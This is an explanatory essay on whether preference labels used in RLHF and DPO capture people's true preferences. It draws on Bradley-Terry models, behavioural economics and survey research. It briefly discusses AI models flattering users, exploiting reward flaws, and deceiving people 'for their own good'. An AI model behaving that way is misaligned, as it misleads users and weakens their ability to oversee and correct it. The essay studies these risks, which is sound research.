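# The assumption that alignment training data reflects true human preferences

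## How preference data is collected and what it is assumed to show

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of that effort relies on human judgements. Developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the ones people picked. The people who judge the answers are called raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers). A label is the record of one judgement, such as "answer A is better than answer B", and preference data is a collection of labels.

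A label shows that someone clicked on response A on one occasion. Calling such labels "preference data" assumes that the click is evidence of what the person wants, and the usual training methods also treat it as a quite specific kind of evidence.

Developers rely on human judgements because nobody knows how to write down a formula for "helpful". A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. People can usually tell a good answer from a bad one, and they find this far easier than writing a good one themselves. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, gives this as a core reason why relying on human judgements works so well.

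### From a comparison to a trained model

The modern technique was developed in robotics and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A typical reply took three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to score with a hand-written rule.

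Five years later Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to the language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and worked in three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. On these comparisons the team trained a reward model: a second model that gives any answer a single score, standing in for human approval.
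3. The language model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its final stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model had replaced the raters by then, so any error in how it predicted their preferences could pass into the finished system. Partly for this reason, the team added a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in stage 1, since a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Still, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

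Collecting preference data has since become an industry. Lambert writes that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, under detailed instructions that the buyer and vendor agree on in advance. Raters may pick the better of two replies or mark on a graded scale how much better one is, and some interfaces let them declare a tie. Chatbot users also supply labels when they choose between two replies shown side by side or click a thumbs-up button. Before training, developers commonly reduce all these labels to which reply in each pair was chosen and which was rejected. Outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI systems.

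### The formula that turns choices into scores

To train a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores, which nobody can observe, with choices, which raters make in plain view. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater chooses A over B at

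$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Run backwards, the formula turns a split among raters into a gap between scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)}.$$

If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1.0. An even split gives a gap of zero. A gap of 2 means that about 88 of 100 raters choose A, and a gap of 3 means that about 95 do. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

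Training adjusts the reward model's scores to minimize a total penalty. Each label adds $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice. For the 100 labels in the example, the total is $-73 \ln P(A \succ B) - 27 \ln P(B \succ A)$, which is smallest when $P(A \succ B)$ is 0.73. Training therefore reproduces the raters' split, whatever caused it.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, and a score of zero has no special meaning. As Lambert stresses, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

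The formula also makes predictions about people's choices that could be false. If 73 in 100 people choose A over B, and 73 in 100 choose B over C, the gaps between their scores add up, and 88 in 100 should choose A over C. If a majority chooses C over A instead, no set of scores can fit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that human choices do form such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Teaching texts tend not to treat this as a serious problem. The Bradley-Terry model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic", according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), and Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

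Lambert is harsher in *Lecture 8*. The classic justification for putting preferences on one numerical scale is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires, among other things, that a person's preferences cover every pair of options and never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert holds that essentially none of the theorem's conditions are true of RLHF. This is compatible with his milder verdict, because a formula can predict most choices well and still be a poor account of what produces them. The difference starts to matter once training treats the fitted score as what people want.

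### How rational is the rater?

Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of a broader rule, the Boltzmann choice model, which psychologists and economists also use. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to many kinds of human feedback, from picking between two clips to switching a robot off. In each case the person chooses an option $c$ from a set of options, with probability

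$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

With only A and B in the set, the sum has two terms, and setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

The rationality parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably a person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. For two answers whose scores differ by 1, a rater with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, and a rater with $\beta = 3$ does so about 95% of the time. The error rate approaches zero as $\beta$ grows. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best option and are otherwise as random as possible, so a wider margin means a lower $\beta$.

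Labels on a pair reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the score gap. A split of 73 to 27 fits a gap of 1 with a $\beta$ of 1 and a gap of 2 with a $\beta$ of one half equally well. Standard RLHF leaves $\beta$ out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1 for every rater and every question.

This account of error is narrow because it assumes that raters often make mistakes when two answers are close in quality and almost never when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues doubted this in 2017, reasoning that people make some mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice. They therefore assumed that a rater responds at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted share of votes for even the best clip at 95%. Under their version, the same 73 votes in 100 imply a gap of about 1.13 instead of 1.0. Any score inferred from choices therefore depends on a prior belief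 about how people make mistakes.

### How DPO shortens the route

RLHF trains one model to score answers and then uses it to train another, which is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known mathematical fact about the final stage of RLHF. If training maximises the score minus a penalty for drift, the ideal model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

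$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x, y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $k$ is the optimisation strength: how hard training pushes towards high scores. (Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for $1/k$, the weight of the penalty. It has nothing to do with the rationality of raters.)

Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

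The leftover term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The resulting formula expresses the raters' choices in terms of the language model's probabilities, which training can adjust directly until they fit the labels.

In the running example with $k = 1$, the ideal model multiplies the starting odds of A against B by $73/27$, or about 2.7. With $k = 10$, it multiplies them by $(73/27)^{10}$, or roughly 21,000. A modest majority among raters can therefore lead the model to produce A rather than B almost every time.

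DPO simplifies training considerably but keeps the full assumption. Rafailov and colleagues still write that the preferences are "assumed to be generated by some latent reward model", and they treat the labels as samples from it.

### The complaint about algorithms and data

RLHF and DPO are examples of what *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls algorithm-centred alignment, which is work to improve reward models, loss functions and training procedures. The paper contrasts this with data-centred alignment, which is work on whether the feedback is accurate and represents the range of people the system will affect. Typical concerns in algorithm-centred work are models that exploit flaws in the reward and how to combine conflicting preferences, while those in data-centred work are bias, unreliable raters and the cost of collecting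 good labels at scale.

They criticise algorithm-centred work for assuming that its data is perfect, in the sense of "reflecting the true human preference", and argue that even a well-designed algorithm will fail if this assumption is false. They support this with their own study, which traced unreliable labels in a popular dataset to six sources.

Preference-training methods assume that labels depart from preferences only in tolerable ways, so the charge that they assume perfect labels is too strong. The Bradley-Terry formula itself predicts that 27 raters in 100 will go against the majority when two responses' scores differ by 1. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, and also allowed for random responses. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people" and not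 to human values in any broader sense. The weaker assumption is still open to criticism, and it is easier to test once broken into parts.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF labels may not reflect genuine preferences. They break the assumption that labels do reflect them into three premises: people have preferences about the answers, the task captures those preferences, and combining many raters recovers the true signal. It helps to split the second premise into the rater's judgement and the recording of it, making four premises in total, because a better form can fix the recording but may leave the judgement unchanged.

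1. *The rater has a preference between the two answers.* This is not a given. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT replies so close in content that he uses them to illustrate how noisy such data can be. An interface without a tie option collects a label from a pair like that anyway.
2. *The rater's judgement follows that preference.* Someone who wants a correct answer can still pick the wrong one. Raters may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a response that is mistaken, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.
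3. *The label records that judgement.* Some early projects collected judgements on an eight-point scale and then kept only the direction, so a faint leaning and a firm conviction became the same label. Instructions intervene as well. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training labels, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".
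4. *The errors that remain are of the kind the formula allows for.* Mistakes that favour no particular sort of answer are random error, and they tend to cancel out over many labels. Mistakes that lean the same way each time, such as a weakness for confident prose, are systematic error, and they do not.

All four concern the rater, whose preference may not match the user's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the customers who wrote them meant.

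### The limiting argument

Suppose now that everything on the algorithmic side works perfectly. Critics of RLHF can still argue as follows.

1. The training algorithm receives prompts, answers and labels. It has no other access to what people want.
2. If two groups of people want different things but produce the same labels, training on either group therefore yields the same model.
3. Labels sometimes depart from preferences.
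4. With unlimited labels and flawless optimisation, the scores match the raters' pattern of judgements, and the model gives the highest-scoring answers.
5. So a perfect optimiser reaches the answers that people judge best, which need not be the answers they prefer.

This concern is nearly as old as the use of human preferences to train language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that good ratings from the same pool of raters show that the model has fit their judgements, but do not show that those judgements "capture what we really care about".

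Labels sometimes depart from preferences, but not every departure does lasting harm. If 100 raters all prefer A and 20 of them click the wrong button by accident, the labels split 80 to 20, the reward model scores A above B, and more data only makes the correct ranking more certain. (The size of the gap, $\ln 4$ or about 1.4, reflects the accident rate and is a poor measure of how much better A is.) Now suppose 100 raters all want accurate answers, and B is accurate while A is wrong but more confidently phrased. If the phrasing persuades 60 of them, the labels split 60 to 40 for A. More data then makes the wrong ranking more certain, and a better optimiser follows it more faithfully. The argument against treating labels as true preferences therefore holds for systematic error but mostly not for random error. How strongly it applies to real systems depends on how much of the error in their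 labels is systematic and how much of that an algorithm could correct.

Agreement between raters does not establish that their choices reflect true preferences. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That rate would result if every pair were moderately hard, with about 84% of raters favoring the same response, or if raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Raters who share a bias toward confident answers can also agree with one another while making the same mistake.

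Testing with new raters doesn't settle whether the data reflects true preferences either. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on preferences from some of their raters and tested them on preferences from the others. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% for the raters used in training to 69.6% for the rest. Contractors who had produced no training data also liked InstructGPT about as much as the original ones did. These results count against the worry that the model had merely learned the quirks of a few individuals, but neither test would detect an error that most people make.

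Real systems also fall well short of the limit that the argument describes. Lambert and Calandra report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models of the time often agreed with at most 60 to 75% of the labels held back from training, and that nobody knew how high agreement could go given how much raters disagree. Some of the shortfall may be due to noise in the labels, which no model should reproduce.

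The best reply to the critics is that all four premises plausibly hold in many comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues, themselves critics, grant this when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think that many tasks with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. Lambert's teaching example, which compares two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue, seems to do so. One explanation says that air molecules scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths, and the other says that light does something with the atmosphere and it's basically physics. A rater's choice between them is unlikely to mislead anyone. The InstructGPT results also fit this defence. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the trained models made up information 21% of the time, compared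 with 41% for GPT-3.

But most of the learning has to come from harder pairs than the one about the sky. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a model format and coarse refusals but nothing subtle about truthfulness. Developers also prefer to collect labels on answers from the model they are training, or a close relative, and these answers tend to be similar. Pairs of similar outputs already played a large role in the 2019 experiments, in which the researchers agreed with their hired raters on only 38% of judgements about sentiment and 46% about summaries when raters picked the best of four. As models improve, obviously bad answers become rarer, and more of the useful comparisons are ones for which the premises are least secure.

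## What counts as a person's true preference

All four premises refer to a preference that a label can capture or miss, so anyone who calls a label wrong needs to explain what it should have recorded. Much later work starts from the list in Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which says an AI system could follow a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. AI researchers often confuse these targets, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), and the choice between them changes which labels count as errors.

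Suppose a woman wants to open a café and asks a chatbot for comments on her business plan. The plan is weak because sales would not cover the rent even with every seat full. She gets two replies, one that praises her vision and suggests a better logo and one that explains the shortfall, and she rates the flattering one higher.

| What "true preference" means | What settles it | Is her label wrong? |
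|---|---|---|
| Revealed: what she chooses | Her click, or the pattern across many clicks | No, unless her finger slipped or the click was out of character |
| Stated: what she says she wants | Her own account of what she wants from an adviser | Yes if she asked for honest criticism, no if she asked for encouragement |
| Informed: what she would want if she knew the facts and thought them through | What she would pick once she understood the rent problem | Probably, since she presumably wants a café that survives |
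| Her good, or what she has reason to want | How each reply would affect her life | Yes if the flattery costs her her savings, even if she never comes to agree |

### From the click to the person's good

The idea of revealed preference comes from economics. If a shopper buys three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges cost the same, an economist infers that she prefers the first bundle and gives it a higher number, without claiming to measure any feeling. In its strict form, the theory doesn't allow for mistaken choices. RLHF relaxes this slightly by treating occasional inconsistent choices as random errors that average out. A single vote for flattery can therefore count as an error, but consistent votes for flattery are treated as a preference for it.

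Gabriel grants that revealed preferences have practical advantages, since an AI system can observe behaviour and economists have long studied this approach. But behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people actually face, and he sees no clear reason why behaviour should have authority over what AI systems do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to poor circumstances).

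A person's choices can also reflect opposing preferences. The woman who enjoyed the flattery might pay an accountant next week to find flaws in the plan. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered. A person has immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of who she is and more abstract values all at once, and these can conflict. The click may serve her wish for comfort, and hiring the accountant may serve her wish for a working business. Both wishes are hers, and we can't tell from her behaviour which should take priority.

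The last row of the table covers views on which preferences are not decisive. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that satisfying a preference is not what makes a person's life go well. He treats preferences as evidence about well-being, which is useful because people usually have sensible beliefs about what is good for them, but poor where those beliefs are false. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes a related proposal to align AI with values, roughly "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". On that approach, a developer would ask the woman what she looks for in good advice and judge the replies by her answer.

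These definitions lead to different methods. A method that infers a person's goals directly from behaviour aims at revealed preference. One that models the person's cognitive biases and tries to correct for them aims at informed preference, so it needs a theory of what the person would want without those biases.

### What people say they want from AI

People's general statements about what they want from AI often conflict with a vote for a flattering response. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, presented at a conference in June 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It uses PRISM, an existing survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, with census-representative samples from the UK and the US. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe in two to five sentences how it should and shouldn't behave.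 One researcher marked which values people requested or rejected in each answer, and a second independently marked a tenth of the answers.

Truthfulness came first, with 49% of people asking for it. Friendly helpfulness came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each and safety at 21%.

People who wanted AI to be truthful didn't all mean the same thing by it. Most only used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, others wanted all sides so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular truths that they feared AI would censor. People disagreed more openly on other matters, such as whether AI should seem human. Of the 229 who raised that question, 57% were in favour and 33% against. Many also attached conditions that choosing between two replies can't express, such as that AI should never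 sound human "unless otherwise asked".

To compare these wishes with behaviour, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale randomly sampled 50 conversations between PRISM participants and AI models and spent up to 30 minutes checking each factual claim. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. They suggest that users may be making models less truthful without knowing it.

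Two cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Nor do they show that users secretly care little about truth. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong figures or invented book titles credited to real authors, and a person can miss an invented title and still want real ones. Knowledge made a large difference. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and took the accurate replies for propaganda, but may have wanted the truth as much as anyone. In such cases, people's choices differ from their stated preferences because they lack a fact or disbelieve it, and an informed-preference view would treat the stated preference as the true one.

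The survey also has limits. The two human coders agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, so the answers mostly record what came to mind. For the same reason, omissions are hard to interpret. Few of the 51% who left out truthfulness can have wanted an AI that misleads them, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people may not mention what they take for granted. Their argument is weaker when they treat persistent made-up facts in well-funded models as a sign that training fails to identify what people want, because developers may know that users want accuracy and still not know how to deliver it.

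Nor is a statement automatically closer to the truth than a click. Asking for honest criticism costs nothing until the criticism arrives.

### The rational self beneath the errors

If clicks and statements can both mislead, one response is to correct them, as economists tried to do before AI researchers did. Economists had long assumed that people have stable preferences and had judged policies by how well they satisfied those preferences, until experiments showed that choices shift with details that shouldn't matter. Many behavioural economists responded with what Hausman calls preference purification. They treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and judge policies by the result. For Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" famous, that means what people would choose with full attention, complete information,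 unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reviews these proposals, one of which works much like a learning algorithm. In that proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave contradictory answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a psychological model to his answers, with parameters for how he distorts probabilities and how much more heavily he weighs losses than gains. She then resets those parameters to the values a perfectly rational person would have and chooses the treatment the corrected model recommends.

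Infante and colleagues object that this only makes sense if a person contains an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They see no reason to think that such preferences generally exist. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, so something does seem irrational here, but that doesn't make either figure the true value.

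Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Joe eats in a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, plus perfect information, intelligence and self-control. If reasoning could establish the right trade-off between pleasure and health, SuperReasoner would choose the same dessert regardless of the display. If it can't, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without making an error in reasoning, and Joe has no corrected preference to recover.

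They do accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, the tariffs can be ranked objectively, because everyone would rather pay less. A household that pays more than it needs to has therefore made a mistake. They see no equivalent objective ranking for cake and fruit.

The café label mixes the two. Whether sales cover the rent is arithmetic, like the tariff. How much discouragement is worth bearing for candour is more like the cake. A developer could be fairly confident that the woman missed something about the rent, but would have very little basis for correcting her taste for a warm tone. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) raises the same doubt about AI training. Correcting feedback for psychological effects seems to require a model in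 which those effects obscure people's "true" values, and the paper questions whether such values correspond to anything real.

Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is ordinary evidence that he would rather have the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that regret depends on the situation too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might have regretted having to eat fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. Asking him which regret reflects his true preference doesn't help if his answer also depends on his situation.

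The argument from regret works better for the café owner than for Joe, who learns nothing new about cake by looking in the mirror. If she regrets the flattery after the café closes, she has learned something about her plan.

People also disown choices on reflection alone. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage described changing his own answer to one of two questions about gambles. In the first, he could have $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million with an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he could have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Like many people, Savage initially chose the certain money in the first and the larger prize in the second, a combination that violates his own theory of rational choice. He then pictured each question as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each question, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same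 whichever option he takes, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter, and on those tickets the two questions are identical. He therefore changed his second answer and regarded the original as an error.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether ordinary people react in the same way. They gave subjects an incentive to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Subjects whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. 60% of subjects selected all six standard rules, while under 2% selected all six control rules, so agreeableness doesn't explain the endorsements. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, built a survey method on the same idea. They confront people with their inconsistent choices and treat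 the reconsidered answers as a better measure of their preferences.

This is good evidence against strict revealed preference, since people evidently don't regard all their own choices as authoritative. It is weaker evidence for a true preference that was there all along. Savage could have restored consistency by changing his first answer instead, and the theory doesn't favour either change. The same problem arises if we drop the inner agent and define purified preferences as those a person would hold if all her attitudes fitted together, because they could fit together in several ways. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments and notes that they involve some "education" or "preaching", so some subjects may have revised their choices because of the lesson. The experiments also concern lotteries, which are very different from replies to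 a business plan.

### When neither option is better

Purification assumes that a well-informed person would have a preference, but sometimes she wouldn't. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying home with his elderly mother. He may know exactly what each choice would achieve and still find neither better. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, and Wang calls a choice between such options a "hard choice".

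The usual way to tell incommensurable options from equal ones is the small improvement test. Suppose the student learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight, but he is still torn. His options were not equal, because if they had been, the small improvement would have made him choose the fight.

A reward model cannot represent this, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. Say the café owner can't rank a gentle reply that raises half of the plan's problems (A) against a blunt reply that raises all of them (B). Adding a useful figure to the blunt reply gives B+, which she picks over B 88% of the time. She still can't rank B+ against A, so when she has to choose, she picks each half the time, as she does with B and A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these choices require B+ to score two points above B and both to score the same as A, which is impossible. With equally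 many labels on each pair, the best-fitting scores predict that she will pick B+ over A 63% of the time, a preference she doesn't have, and B+ over B only 75% of the time, which understates her actual preference.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences, and suggests keeping several scores for each option instead of one. A minority of philosophers hold that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that choices are hard only because we don't know which is the case. If they are right, there is a true ranking for purification to uncover even in these cases.

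The stakes vary. Wang's other example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, where tossing a coin seems fine, and many pairs of chatbot replies are surely like that. But people can also form a preference where they had none by deliberating, without learning any new facts. If the café owner does so next week, her new preference won't show that today's label was wrong. Many preferences may form only while a person is answering, which would make this more common than Sartre's example suggests.

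### Standards other than preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that alignment should stop treating preferences as basic. A preference ranks two options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. One woman may pick the flattering reply because she is exhausted, and another because she believes the sales forecast. Their labels are identical, but they would want different things from the next reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps: the person evaluates the options by several values, weighs those values against one another where possible, and then decides. They recommend aligning AI with standards that fit the system's social role and that the people it affects have negotiated. On this view, a label favouring the flattering reply is wrong whatever the client prefers, because a good business adviser mentions the rent. The hard part is then getting people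 to agree on the standards.

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) also distrust negotiation, because people with bad values can agree on bad standards. They would train AI to be as competent as possible within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave room within those limits for cultural differences and legitimate disagreements. They present this as what people aspire to on reflection, whereas in the moment people often reward agreement. Advice on a business plan, for example, should be judged by whether the business achieves the user's own goal.

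This handles the café well, but results depend partly on luck, so they would be a noisy guide to the quality of any single piece of advice. Kazeev and Phan also have to explain why accuracy and honesty come first. They reply that these have external benchmarks and do not depend on what a population prefers. Benchmarks offer a way to measure accuracy and honesty, but the claim that people aspire to them is still about what people want. The PRISM answers support that claim only in part, because people understood truthfulness so differently.

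Anyone who overrides the click can be accused of paternalism, because they are deciding what the woman really wants. Infante and colleagues think that calling the choice a mistake makes paternalism easier to accept. A planner who "corrects" an adult's choice can claim to serve that adult's own judgement, whereas a parent who limits a toddler's chocolate doesn't pretend that the child is wrong about liking it. Conitzer and colleagues also worry that correction might discard valuable information and that someone could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback. For example, a company tired of complaints about refusals could decide that the complainers were biased.

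Kazeev and Phan acknowledge a related danger in their own proposal, which is that a system trained purely on outcomes could learn to deceive people for their own good. It might, for instance, leave out whatever could tempt the woman to go ahead with a doomed plan. They regard this as the mirror image of flattery and rule it out by requiring honesty even when deception would lead to a better outcome. Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their own evaluations, from steering people by their psychological weaknesses, which does not. Telling the woman about the rent and letting her choose again is rational persuasion, but silently reversing her label is harder to defend. Still, the objection doesn't show that her click reflected her true preference. If she had asked for honest criticism, a system that flattered her from then on because of one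 click would be overriding her too.

Some people think these questions don't need settling yet. A model aligned with biased human values would be good enough, they argue, because it would keep people safe while they worked out what they truly value, perhaps with help from AI. This argument has considerable merit, since few people would approve of a disaster they could recognise, and a chatbot that is too kind about café plans does little harm by comparison. But it assumes that the errors stay small as models grow more capable, and that people remain able to notice and correct them. Kanwal and Tran give a reason to doubt the second assumption, since AI systems help to shape what people attend to and come to want. After years with a flattering model, people may ask for less criticism, which could weaken the judgement they would need to correct the model's errors.

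## Answers given without a settled preference

The first of the four premises is that the rater prefers one of the answers. People rarely leave a comparison blank, but they may choose an answer without preferring it. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no view, and they call such an answer a non-attitude. In other cases people form a view while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. The café owner might judge her two replies by their warmth after a bad day, but with the rent in mind after reading a bank statement. Either way, her label looks the same as one that reflects a firm preference.

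### Non-attitudes in opinion surveys

The classic evidence comes from Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by flipping a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so.

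People can change their minds in two years, so Converse checked whether opinions had drifted gradually. If they had, a person's answer from two years ago should predict today's answer better than one from four years ago, but the older answers predicted just as well. He found only one plausible model that fit this pattern, in which some people hold opinions that never change and everyone else answers at random. He tested it on the question that seemed most likely to fit, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power, and the fit was almost perfect. Other questions fit somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

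If a share $s$ of people have a fixed opinion and the rest flip a coin, the share who take the same side twice is

$$s + \frac{1 - s}{2}.$$

Setting this to 13/20 gives $s = 0.3$, so on a typical question about 70% of people would have no opinion. They would also be hard to identify, because a quarter of these coin-flippers would give the same answer in all three interviews by chance, making up over a third of the people who gave consistent answers.

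Converse tested whether bad wording explained the unstable answers by picking out people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much more stable, so the wording worked well enough for people who cared. Later researchers have fitted similar data with models in which most people do hold opinions but surveys measure them imprecisely, so the 70% figure is open to dispute.

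Comparing two chatbot answers is also more concrete than taking a position on electrical power, but a very small recent retest produced a similar figure over a much shorter interval. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to repeat comparisons between the same stored answers, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the participant had called one answer "much better". Chance agreement was not exactly 50% because the scale also offered "about the same".

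### Preferences that depend on the question

A person can also answer a question the same way every time, yet give the opposite answer when it is asked differently. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed this with 173 students and pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average.

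The students first chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they priced the long shot higher. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher in only 6% of cases.

Neither indifference nor carelessness explains these reversals. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4, and their ratings averaged 3.10 for the safe bets they later reversed on and 3.06 for those they stuck with. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money and saw every pair three times, with a reminder of their earlier choices before the final decision. They still reversed 56% of their choices of the safe bet.

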